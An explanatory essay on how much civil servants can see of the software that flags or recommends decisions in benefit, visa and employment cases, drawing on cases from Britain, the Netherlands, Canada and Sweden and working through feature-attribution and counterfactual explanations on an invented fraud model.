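# Transparency of the decision process for civil servants who check algorithmic recommendations

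## What is an official asked to do when software recommends a decision?

Public authorities in many countries use software to help make decisions about individual cases, such as whether a household qualifies for a benefit, whether a fraud team looks at a claim, or how quickly someone follows up a report about a child. The software produces a score, flag, classification, draft or summary, and a civil servant usually then confirms, changes or rejects the outcome it points to. Any such output is a recommendation if the authority intends a civil servant to use it in deciding a case. The official is the civil servant who makes that choice and answers for the decision.

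A request for a benefit advance in Britain is an ordinary example. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, wait some time for their first payment. Those who cannot cover their bills until then can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites a National Audit Office count of 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the online service's first year and a half. DWP responded in part with a machine-learning model, which it has used since 2021.

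The Universal Credit system sends claim data to the model in real time, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the record of the tool published in December 2025. The model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances, returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. DWP does not show the employee the risk rating or disclose that a model picked the file. It also mixes in a randomly chosen control group, so a given file may have been selected by chance. DWP says it does this to guard against human bias. Rejected claimants can appeal or ask again, and their underlying claim to Universal Credit continues separately. Over three years, Trendall reports, staff rejected around 7,000 of the requests the model had classed as high risk.

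The last step, deciding the claim, is a legal act. Northern Ireland pays Universal Credit through its own ministry, the Department for Communities, whose *Advice for Decision Making Guide* (2017) sets out what this step involves. Under a principle from a 1943 Court of Appeal judgment, suitably trained officials act in the department's name because a minister cannot personally take every decision for which he is responsible. They must follow the department's approved guidance, consider all the evidence and apply the law to the facts of each case. Where the law leaves discretion, their judgement must be reasonable and unbiased. The decision becomes valid once the official has properly recorded it, and takes full effect once the department has notified it. An official who declined a claim merely because software had flagged it would fall short of this standard.

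### Checking a case and testing a model

The official has to validate each recommendation, which means checking that it rests on correct data and on arguments the law allows. Data scientists also use "validation" to mean statistically testing a model over thousands of cases. DWP does this kind of testing too, and the results show why such testing cannot replace the official's check.

DWP reports in a fairness assessment with the same title as the record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that the model is about three times better at finding risky requests than random selection. For each group of claimants, DWP divides the share of requests that the model classed as high risk by the same share in a comparator group. It then does the same with the share of high-risk requests that officials went on to refuse. A ratio of 1 means parity, and DWP calls anything below 0.80 or above 1.25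 notable. The reasoning is that if the model refers one group more often, officials should also find more to refuse among that group's referrals. The two ratios moved together for claimants under 35, but the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals even though officials refused the referred requests at an equivalent rate. DWP also found mismatches in some other age groups and decided to retrain the model.

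A model's accuracy is measured across a population of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in fifty is fraudulent. If the model is three times better than chance, about three of every fifty requests it flags will be fraudulent, and the other 47 will come from honest people. The official has one of those fifty files and must find out whether it is fraudulent.

The statistics on the model's performance depend on how accurately officials decide individual cases, because DWP counts a referral as correct when a human decision maker refused the payment. If officials wrongly refuse honest claimants, the model looks more accurate than it is. Hiding the risk rating helps prevent this, because an official who cannot tell a high-risk file from a control file cannot be swayed by the rating.

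### Where the recommendation enters

The advances model only selects cases for examination. DWP is testing another model that picks Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Review programme, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*. The article also cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab that found only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. An official who receives a selected case can in principle decide it afresh from the evidence. But no one can tell from one file whether the model refers non-UK nationals more often than the results justify, or whether it missed a fraud elsewhere.

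Other software proposes the outcome itself. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the eligibility platforms of American states, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which encode benefit policy as software rules. Caseworkers often review sample outputs before the results become final. An official in this position starts with an answer and looks for reasons to depart from it. This can easily lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information contradicts it.

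Software can also supply the facts and the text on which the official decides. DWP has begun requiring banks to search accounts that receive certain benefits for signs that the holder may no longer qualify. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) gives the example of savings above £16,000, the upper limit for Universal Credit. The bank sends DWP the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account meets the criterion. It may also have to give the date the balance first passed the limit. The code rules out automatic decisions about entitlement based on this information alone. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, which announced the first such notice, says that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing.

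Even so, the savings figure given to the official may be accurate but belong to the wrong person, even though it looks like an established fact. Some claimants have an appointee, someone else whose account receives the benefit for them, so the savings that the bank reports may be the appointee's own. According to the code, the law forbids DWP to send banks any personal data, so the banks cannot filter out these accounts and DWP has to identify them afterwards. A machine-written summary of a case file carries a similar risk, because the official may read it instead of the documents it summarises.

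The bank flag both selects a case and supplies a fact about it, so one output can have both roles. The roles are still worth distinguishing because a mistake in selection wastes an official's or a claimant's time, while a mistaken fact can be used directly in the decision.

### Five types of system

An official who knows only that a system recommends decisions knows little about what there is to inspect. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a system that "suggests" a decision might produce a single risk score or paragraphs of text. They therefore sort public-sector systems by technical make-up, and distinguish two types only where the difference changes what people can do with the system, such as inspect its logic or contest its result.

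In a hand-coded system, programmers write the rules. The state eligibility platforms are hand-coded, and they typically failed because someone had coded a rule wrongly. An official could in principle read the rule and compare it with the statute, although thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to follow.

A glass-box system learns its rules from data and leaves them open to inspection, at least by experts. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that gives each variable a fixed weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. An official could look up the weights and see which facts about the family raised the score. DWP runs what appears to be a simpler system of the same type on the messages that claimants send to their case managers. DWP's *Urgent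 Journal Messages* says the system is meant to help staff answer urgent messages sooner. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) explains that the software searches for certain words and phrases, multiplies them by weights, and marks the message as urgent if the result passes a threshold. Weights of this kind show what counted towards a score, but not whether the facts that went in were true.

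A system is a black box when even experts cannot understand the logic it has learned. Deep neural networks are the usual example. Rystrøm and colleagues think a risk-scoring model of this type probably caused the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud. An official could check the input data and test how changing it affects the output, but would have only approximations of the model's reasoning.

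DWP describes the advances model as a supervised binary classifier, which could be either an inspectable regression or an opaque network. The department withholds the architecture because it says disclosure could help fraudsters, and by Trendall's count it redacted 17 fields of the record in total. This secrecy mainly affects the public, but the official who handles the referral does not even learn that a model was involved.

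General-purpose systems, of which large language models are the familiar example, are black boxes that a developer, usually an outside company, has trained on broad tasks such as predicting text. An authority then adapts them to its own work. New York City built its MyCity chatbot on large language models to guide business owners through the rules, and the chatbot wrongly suggested to employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An official could check such text against the law and the source documents but could not inspect the training data, and the model's explanation of an answer might not match the process that produced it.

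Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that act over a series of steps and affect their surroundings. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-coded rules, so that a language model can query public databases on a citizen's behalf. MyCity and Bürokratt serve the public directly, but an authority can give its officials the same technology. An official would then need a log of which databases the system queried, what they returned and what the system did next. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that findings about chatbots, where a person can review each output, do not carry over to systems that act across several databases without a review of every step.

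These distinctions affect how far readers can trust research in this field. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 widely cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. In 50 of them, they could not tell with certainty which type of system the paper studied, and none of the 91 studied an agentic system. A finding about officials and "AI" may therefore apply to software that produces risk scores but not to software that drafts letters.

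### The claim at issue

A case is sensitive if an error would seriously harm a person's rights, livelihood, liberty or family, or if the facts or the law leave room for judgement. A refused advance can be sensitive even though the sum is small, because the applicant may need it to pay the bills. The claim at issue is that an official can validate a recommendation in a sensitive case only with process transparency, which is access to the whole path from legal rule and source data to recommendation and decision, in a form the official can check. This is more than an output explanation, which explains why a system gave a particular output, often by listing the factors that weighed most. The claim is limited to sensitive cases because no department could check 1.4 million advances a year in this way.

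The claim has two parts, which match the duty in the Northern Irish guide to apply the law to the facts. One part is that the data are correct. The Department for Communities defines a fact as a relevant circumstance or occurrence that exists when the official decides and that is "known, accepted or proved to be true". The appointee's savings exist, but they may not be relevant to the benefit claim, in which case they don't meet this definition. To notice this, the official must be able to find out where the savings figure came from and whose account it describes.

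The other half is correct arguments, which means that the law allows the step from the facts to the outcome. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Even if every date in the file is right, the rule may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. The problem is clearer with a fraud score. A request's similarity to past frauds may justify a closer look, but an official needs to base a refusal on evidence about this claimant.

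What looks like data can also contain an argument. In one of the Northern Irish guide's examples, a woman claims Universal Credit as a single person, and an official later determines that she and a partner are living together as a married couple, so her award ends. "Living together" is a legal conclusion drawn from facts about a household. If software supplied it as a classification, the official would need more than that classification to check either the facts or the conclusion drawn from them.

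The words "only" and "whole" in the claim are open to dispute, because officials have never examined every step behind the material they use. Under the same guide, officials deciding on benefits that depend on national insurance contributions usually assume that the contribution record is right, and refer it to the tax authority for a formal decision if someone disputes it. They also decide disability claims with the help of a health professional's report, without being able to see that person's thinking. A defender of the claim can reply that officials have someone to go back to in both cases, but have no comparable option when they are given only a score.

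The advances model is a harder case for those who defend transparency. The official sees nothing of the model, and DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". If the official really does assess the evidence afresh, showing them the model would add little to the decision on a single request. This argument does not hold where software also supplied the evidence, because the official then has nothing independent to assess unless the facts can be traced to their source.

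## What have officials been able to see, and what do they ask for?

Like DWP, other authorities have hidden models from the officials who act on the results. Some have shown officials only a score, and others only the reasons for it. They have also differed in how far they let officials depart from a recommendation, which matters because finding an error doesn't help a claimant if the official can't correct it.

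### A risk score without reasons

The Dutch benefits office, Toeslagen, pays childcare benefit and other allowances. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk and select some for an official to review by hand. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* describes the model as a black box that adapted itself over time and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. The official who reviewed a flagged application got no information about why its score was high.

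The official would have learned little from the score alone. In a letter to parliament, available from the official publications service Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government explained that each application's score depended partly on everyone else's, so a single score gave little indication even of the chance of selection. The office also skipped some high-scoring applications, such as those it had checked recently. According to the letter, the results only made sense across a larger group of high-scoring applications. In November 2019, at the request of an advisory committee, the office analysed the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month, which an official with one file could not have done.

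The official had power over the outcome. According to a report in the files of the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024), the office kept paying a family's existing benefit while an official reviewed a requested change, then paid the amount that followed from the official's conclusion. But an official who didn't know what had raised the score had to search the whole file for a problem that might not exist.

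In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the office's use of childcare benefit applicants' nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. If officials had been shown the reasons for a score, some could have objected to the use of nationality, but others might have found it persuasive. According to the digital rights network EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, the tax authorities manually searched for all applicants of a certain nationality after suspecting some people with links to that nationality of fraud.

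The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to work through a growing backlog of objections and complaints, according to an earlier letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen. Managers ended the model's use for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They approved its privacy impact assessment only in March 2021. The data protection authority also imposed fines for three violations and raised two of the fines because the processing was discriminatory, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, later examined why the wider benefits scandal could happen.

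The benefits office also used the scores outside the reviews they were meant for. An inquiry published in Officiële Bekendmakingen found that the office had systematically shared scores and parts of the model with its screening team, and had used them to choose addresses for joint projects with other agencies. It also used a score once in an investigation that began with a tip about terrorist financing. An official who saw a score in one of these settings would have needed to know that it was meant to sort benefit applications, as well as why it was high.

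### Triage before the official opens the file

From 2015 to 2020, Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into three risk levels. *When is a decision automated?* recounts that nationality was one of the factors and that the risk level determined how closely officials examined an application. Two campaigning organisations, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged the tool in 2020. The Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, but before the case reached court it agreed to stop using the tool.

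Officials still made the decisions, as the Home Office said, but closer examination gives an official more chances to find a reason for refusal. Two equally flawed applications could therefore end differently because an official examined only one of them closely. An official who carefully examined every document in the riskier file could still miss this, because the evidence of unequal treatment was in the files that had received less attention.

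Canada has kept its officials further from the triage. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies the system that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses for temporary resident visas. It analyses IRCC's impact assessment, a standard government questionnaire about the risks of automated systems, and a technical review by Canada's National Research Council. The system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find some applicants eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An official checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The official can also reopen the question of eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it.

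IRCC's assessment states that officials will not know the triage rules or receive any of the system's analysis. Das and colleagues interpret this as a way to shield officials' judgement from the algorithm. DWP gives a similar reason for hiding its advances model. The Canadian design also limits the harm from a wrong automatic finding, because the finding can only favour the applicant.

The official still receives a finding of eligibility without seeing the basis for it. The model is a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The National Research Council praised its transparency but suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The department may therefore have given up some accuracy for a model that people can understand, yet it withholds the model's reasoning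 from the officials who decide the applications.

Hiding the triage also does little to protect an official's judgement if other software shapes what the official reads. Since 2018 IRCC has used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that presents complex visa files in a simplified form. IRCC says that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers and advocates were concerned that officials sometimes relied on the condensed information without reviewing the full application, and that refusals used standard wording with little connection to the evidence.

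Das and colleagues also collected more than 3,000 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 5 per cent concerned these visas, and in them applicants tried to work out what a generic refusal letter meant or how long they would have to wait. One person asked whether a friend's 1,500 Canadian dollars had been too little for a four-hour layover. The posts cannot show whether triage affected any of these decisions, and the official documents only describe how IRCC intends its staff to work. Neither source shows how much of a file an official usually reads.

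### Ten factors and a hidden threshold

The Swedish Public Employment Service gave its officials more information. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) examines a tool that helps them decide who should join Prepare and Match, a programme in which private or other outside providers train and guide jobseekers. The tool classifies each jobseeker as close enough to the job market to manage with little help, suitable for the programme, or too far from the job market and in need of further investigation.

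A neural network first estimates the person's chance of finding work within six months. The employment service trained it on 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period, using facts such as age, education and previous unemployment, and data on the area where the person lived. The software then compares this estimate and the length of the person's current unemployment with thresholds that the employment service sets. Someone who had been unemployed for 500 days and had an estimated 50 per cent chance of finding work would have qualified for the programme under the December 2021 thresholds. The software sometimes randomly reverses results close to a threshold so that the employment service can study the programme's effects.

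Officials saw the recommended result and a ranking of the ten factors that mattered most, but not the estimated chance of finding work or the thresholds. Berman and colleagues give the example of two long-term unemployed people, one with a 5 per cent chance and the other with 45 per cent. The tool could judge both to be too far from the job market, although the second person was close to qualifying. An official would have had a much better case for overriding the recommendation for the second person, but could not tell the two apart.

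The thresholds also reflected the budget and how many places the government wanted to fill. If the employment service tightened them, a jobseeker could lose a place even if their circumstances hadn't changed. A list of facts about the jobseeker would not show that the thresholds had changed, or that the software had reversed a result at random.

The list had problems even as an account of the neural network. The employment service produced it with LIME, a method that approximates a complex model's behaviour around one case with a simpler model. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, and the factors it lists sometimes point towards the opposite result. The employment service also programmed the list to always show the length of current unemployment first, regardless of how much it had mattered. The neural network did not use this figure, which was used only at the threshold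 stage.

The ranking did not show whether a factor counted for or against the applicant, so an official who read "city of residence" could not tell whether the local job market had helped or hurt. The employment service gave its staff a separate document with examples, one of which was that less education would put someone further from the job market. For comparison, Berman and colleagues quote a model letter in which Sweden's social insurance agency reduces a person's sickness benefit for working 24 hours a week, which is more than half time. An official can check both the number of hours and the rule.

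Officials also received no figures on how often the tool was right. Its overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a random baseline. Recommending support for everyone would have scored 82 per cent, because most registered jobseekers were still unemployed six months later. Among young people the tool's accuracy was only 56 per cent. These figures count the second and third results together as needing support, so they do not measure how well the tool separated people suitable for the programme from those too far from the job market, which is the distinction an official would most want to check when someone has just lost a place.

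The rules made it harder for officials to disagree with the tool than to agree. Officials had guidelines to follow the recommendation in most cases, and they had to contact a special working group before giving a place to someone the tool had turned down. The system also generated the explanation to the jobseeker. Officials were accountable for the decision, but they could not verify the reasons given in the explanation and were instructed not to change it.

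The employment service had some grounds for limiting its officials' discretion. In one of its studies, a simple statistical model identified about 60 per cent of the people who would be unemployed for a long time, while officials identified about 10 per cent. The model also raised more false alarms, about 15 per cent against 3 per cent for officials. There was no clear difference for shorter spells of unemployment. Adding officials' impressions of jobseekers' motivation and skills did not improve the model's predictions. But the study tested how well the model and officials could forecast unemployment, not whether they could tell which kind of support would help. Berman and colleagues found no study that compared officials' decisions with and without the tool.

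The researchers' evidence includes internal documents and 15 interviews from 2021, split about evenly between officials and managers or strategists. The employment service refused them access to the model, which some interviewees called a black box. In the employment service's own interviews, some officials were frustrated at not controlling their cases. The employment service introduced a second version of the programme in April 2023, so these findings apply only to the first.

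Accuracy may not have required secrecy here. The employment service had also tested simpler models. One, a linear regression that adds up the effects of separate factors, reached 66 per cent accuracy, and another that combined such regressions with a decision tree reached 74 per cent. Both predicted how long unemployment would last, a slightly different task, so the comparison is only suggestive. An official could have followed either model more easily than the neural network.

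Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool for aged care restricted officials even more. Assessors could not override its result, even if they understood exactly how the tool had gone wrong. More transparency could help them report a fault, but it would not make the assessment their own decision.

### Officials want to check the source

Interview studies offer some evidence of what government staff would like to see, but few focus on officials who decide individual cases. In *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024) interviewed 13 public servants and seven politicians from five Chilean ministries and a Uruguayan agency about software that organises and summarises citizens' comments on policy. The public servants designed and ran policies, so an error in their work would usually distort a summary of public opinion without directly depriving anyone of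 a benefit. One of the researchers had worked in the Chilean government and recruited the first participants through personal contacts, who then suggested others.

These public servants expected to become reviewers of the software's work. Ten of the 13 raised traceability, the ability to follow a result back to the original comments, and nine wanted people to validate the analysis. One wanted to "access the raw data and check if the analysis made sense" and correct it when it was wrong. Another thought public servants needed a basic understanding of the algorithm and a critical approach, but not detailed technical knowledge. They wanted the software's suppliers to explain how it had extracted, filtered and classified the information.

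Public servants' interest in validation may have been partly defensive. Guridi and colleagues report that public servants wanted to reduce their workload but also to avoid being replaced, and ten of them argued for a central human role in the process. Access to the original comments is still just as useful, because a person who receives only a summary cannot discover that it has left out an important complaint.

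Officials who inspect or investigate cases also want to know about the data. For the master's thesis *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv (2023) interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and domain experts at two Dutch national agencies that supervise compliance with the law. The domain experts, who included inspectors, were the actual or prospective users of the software. Several asked for a simple overview of a model's inputs and outputs. They thought it important to know where the data came from and how the developers had turned it into inputs.

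They also wanted proof that a model worked, preferably a comparison of results with and without it. One expert who had taken part in a pilot needed advice on what to do when the person under inspection brought in a lawyer, or when the model pointed to a problem outside the agency's powers. The same expert wanted to be able to tell people why an inspector had come. Knowing which variables had raised a risk score would only partly explain the visit, because the inspector must also have a lawful reason for it.

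Interviews with people who work on public sector models show why the origin of data matters even when a model's reasoning is easy to follow. In late 2016, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries (*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector*, 2018). Most built models or managed projects, so what they said about officials' needs is second-hand, and it predates the current generation of AI. A police modeller described a force that had received very few reports of human trafficking. After a tip-off, the force investigated car washes and found cases there, and the model then began to predict trafficking at car washes.

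An official who asked why an address had a high score could have been told, accurately, that it was a car wash. That answer would have left out that the police had found trafficking at car washes because they had looked for it there. The same modeller had to remove one woman from another model by hand. She called the police whenever her child was out after 10 pm, and usually reported about half an hour later that all was well, so the model learned that children regularly went missing at that time.

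Officials may be the first to recognise errors like these because they often collect the data themselves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at an American child welfare agency, where caseworkers gathered information about families and entered it into algorithms that informed important decisions. When the algorithms worked badly, the caseworkers had to do extra work to fix the process, with little time or money for it. The paper also describes a simple tool, built around the caseworkers' own decision-making, that led to better outcomes for families, though the agency had to invest heavily to make it work.

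### Too much to look at

Officials in Rajiv's study also warned against giving them too much information. Asked what else they needed, one domain expert replied, "Please do not add anymore." The experts already worked with several information systems, and one would have preferred everything to appear in the main program. They needed answers quickly, and one said an explanation that took three days to arrive would be no use.

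One of the two agencies tried to meet its officials' needs with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. Its data scientists turned the results into a dashboard with charts and text, and consulted a few domain experts on the design. The experts seemed to like it, according to one data scientist, but would not use some features that the developers thought essential. The data scientists had also wrongly assumed that a scatter plot would be clear to everyone. Only two of the four domain experts whom Rajiv asked knew that a dashboard existed, and nobody used it regularly.

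A better chart might have solved some of this, though one data scientist doubted it and wondered whether such a complex technique could be simplified without misrepresenting it. The data scientist suggested going back to simpler methods such as decision trees. A domain expert said the explanations were good enough during the pilot because the experts could call the data scientists and ask where an output had come from. The expert expected that once many more people used the system, those connections would weaken and the explanations would no longer be enough.

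That remark helps reconcile the request for more detail about data with the fear of information overload. An inspector does not need to see the history of every figure. For most, it may be enough to know that the history is available and that someone can answer questions about it. If a claimant's recorded savings look wrong, the inspector should be able to trace that figure to its source. This would require less reading than a dashboard of every factor, but the authority would have to keep the records and experts available.

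### Managers and developers have other priorities

Rajiv asked each group why it wanted AI to be explainable. Managers hoped that explanations would help domain experts trust a model, and data scientists hoped that the experts would use the models more. The experts wanted to understand a model's assumptions and criteria, and to be shown that it deserved their trust. An explanation that made an inspector more confident could therefore satisfy a manager even if it did not help the inspector detect errors.

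Four of the five managers thought the exact workings of a model were unimportant for their own work. They asked about its effects, whether it profiled people unfairly, and where its data came from. Domain experts also cared where the data came from. Data scientists wanted to know which explanations to provide and how to present them. Many also wanted more time with the people who would use their models, and one asked for less than an hour a week. A domain expert complained that meetings about the agency's models seemed to include nobody who had ever carried out an inspection.

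These differences also affect decisions about the model itself. Another data scientist described discussions about whether a model should minimise false positives (cases it wrongly flags) or false negatives (cases it misses). The choice determines what kind of errors inspectors encounter, but the discussions were so technical that managers and domain experts struggled to take part. An inspector who receives a flagged case may therefore be dealing with the results of a policy choice that nobody has explained.

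In the study by Guridi and colleagues, five of the seven politicians wanted outsiders to be able to replicate the analysis, but only one of the 13 public servants raised this idea. Six public servants worried about errors in the analysis, while no politician did, and just one politician mentioned human validation. The politicians needed the public to trust the process, whereas the public servants had to work with the results and defend them to their superiors. Publishing the code could satisfy an outside expert without helping a public servant find the comment behind a doubtful summary.

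Some developers had reasons to give officials less information. The analytics lead at a tax agency told Veale and colleagues that its auditors learned only what the model was meant to predict, such as bankruptcy within six months, and which group of businesses it covered. The agency withheld individual risk profiles and indicators so that auditors would not base their investigations on them. The lead feared that auditors would act on their own idea of how the model worked and reintroduce biases that the agency could control in the model's output.

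Veale and colleagues heard other accounts that make this fear plausible. A modeller at a justice ministry said that staff might use a model's output only when it agreed with their intuition. The tax agency's analytics lead found that people lost faith in a model if it left out their favourite risk indicators, even before they looked at its results. Yet the lead still saw a need to explain models to the agency's internal users. For that reason, this agency and another often chose simpler models, although their staff could have built more complex ones.

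The analytics lead who withheld risk profiles from auditors did have to provide explanations to call-centre staff. A new model had begun to flag tax deductions for refusal that the agency had often allowed by mistake in earlier years. The refusals were lawful, but many taxpayers called to complain, and the agency had to build a tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation for each client. Unlike the auditors, who could open an investigation and gather their own evidence, the call-centre staff had to account for a result that had already reached the taxpayer.

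## How does a transparent process differ from an explanation of one output?

The tool the tax agency built for its call-centre staff explained one result at a time. Software can do this by stating how much each fact contributed to the score, describing a change to the facts that would have altered the result, or showing similar past cases. An invented fraud model illustrates what an official can learn from each method.

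The model uses three facts about a claimant: the number of recent address changes, whether the declared income differs from the income on file (1 if it does, 0 if it does not), and the number of forms that arrived late. It combines them as follows:

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 0.8 \times \text{address changes} + 1.2 \times \text{income mismatch} + 0.5 \times \text{late forms}$$

The odds are the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A log-odds score of z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). Claimants average 0.5 address changes, 0.1 mismatches and 0.4 late forms. The authority flags any case with a probability above 0.30. One claimant has an address change, a mismatch and a late form, which gives a score of −0.5 and a probability of about 0.38. The software flags the case, and an official receives the file.

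### Dividing the score among the facts

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the score. The best-known version is SHAP, the method behind the little-used dashboard in Rajiv's study. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players.

The calculation starts with no information about the claimant and adds the facts one at a time, noting how far each one moves the model's expected output. The size of a step can depend on which facts came before it, so the method averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature i is:

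$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, S is any set of features that excludes i, and f(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the values of the features in S. Bars around a set mean the number of features in it. The fraction is the share of possible feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are six orderings, so the fraction is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if it contains one feature and 1/3 if it contains two.

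For a linear model, which multiplies each fact by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, the formula becomes much simpler. If the method treats the features as independent, each fact moves the score by the same amount in every order:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

This is the coefficient times the distance from the average. The address change contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.40, the mismatch 1.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.08 and the late form 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30. Together they account for the whole distance between −2.28, the score at the averages, and the claimant's −0.5. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's constant, here −3, as the starting point for linear models, but the contributions don't add up from there.)

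The official learns which facts set this claimant's score apart from the average, and by how much. Both depend on which group the average is taken from. If the authority compared the claimant with young renters who had moved 1.2 times on average, the address change would contribute 0.8 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.16, and moving house would appear to lower the risk. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that nobody can interpret an attribution without knowing the comparison and the other assumptions behind it.

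### Changing the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the facts that would have led the model to a different result. "Minimal" can mean changing the fewest facts or staying closest to the original facts, so one case can have many valid counterfactuals, as Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*.

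The invented claimant has three counterfactuals that each change a single fact. The probability would be about 0.15 without the income mismatch, 0.21 without the address change, and 0.27 without the late form. All three probabilities are below the threshold, so a rule that prefers the fewest changes does not single one out. If the software displays only one, it might just as easily be the late form as the mismatch.

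The two methods also give different numbers for the same fact. The mismatch contributes 1.08, but removing it lowers the score by 1.20, because the contribution is measured from the average of 0.1 rather than from zero. An official who read the contribution as the effect of correcting the record would be slightly wrong here, and could be badly wrong in a model where facts interact.

Counterfactuals mainly suit people who want to know what they could do differently, but officials can also use them to identify the facts on which the flag depends. In this case, an error in any one of the three would have been enough to cause the flag.

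### Finding similar cases

Software can also find past cases that resemble the current one and show the official how they turned out. Some methods look for a close match with the opposite result, so that the official can see what differed between the two cases. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts explanations of this kind, along with SHAP attributions, for an invented credit application. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The study had only nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, and it covered fully automated decisions, so it is weak evidence about caseworkers.

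Officials might still find a past case more familiar than a chart, but the software measures similarity using the model's features. It might treat ten past claimants as similar because each had one address change, one mismatch and one late form, even though some had hidden a job and others had employers who paid them late. The law may treat these two groups very differently. The recorded outcomes are also only as reliable as the officials' past decisions.

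### A faithful explanation of a faulty file

The official sees that the income mismatch contributed most and opens the record behind it. The office had put another person's payslip in the file. Once the official removes it, the mismatch disappears, the probability falls to about 0.15 and the software no longer flags the case.

| | Coefficient | Average | Contribution with the wrong payslip | Contribution after correction |
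|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Income mismatch | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.08 | −0.12 |
| Late forms | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | | | −0.50 | −1.70 |
| Probability of fraud | | | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The explanation was faithful both times, in that it correctly described what had produced the output. The model received a 1 for the mismatch and correctly multiplied it by 1.2. Checking the arithmetic would have revealed no fault before or after the correction. The error was visible only on the payslip, which had another person's name on it.

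To find the error, the official needed to trace the income discrepancy back to the document. A better explanation method would not have helped, because every such method takes the model's inputs as given. An official who read only the list of factors might even have become more suspicious, since an income discrepancy sounds like a good reason to suspect fraud.

Suppose instead that the payslip really was the claimant's. The probability of 0.38 would be correct, but it still would not prove fraud. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 62 of every 100 claimants with this score are not committing fraud. The authority chose the threshold of 0.30 based on how many cases it wants its officials to examine, not on how much evidence a refusal requires.

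Raising the threshold would not solve this. Even at 0.95, the official would have to establish what this claimant had earned and declared, and whether the difference had an innocent reason. The corrected probability of 0.15 does not show that the claimant is honest either. None of the three explanations would reveal that an official had treated the score as proof, because that mistake happens after the model produces the score. To avoid it, the official has to know what the flag is for and which facts the law requires for a refusal.

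### Two objects of transparency

Output explanations and process transparency can therefore reveal different errors:

| | Object | Question answered | Errors revealed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One score and its inputs | Which facts moved this score away from the average? | Weight on an irrelevant or unlawful factor | False inputs, facts the model never received, and a score treated as proof |
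| Counterfactual | One result and the changes that would alter it | What would have led to another result? | A result that depends on a trivial or unlawful factor | False inputs, and any alternative that the software does not display |
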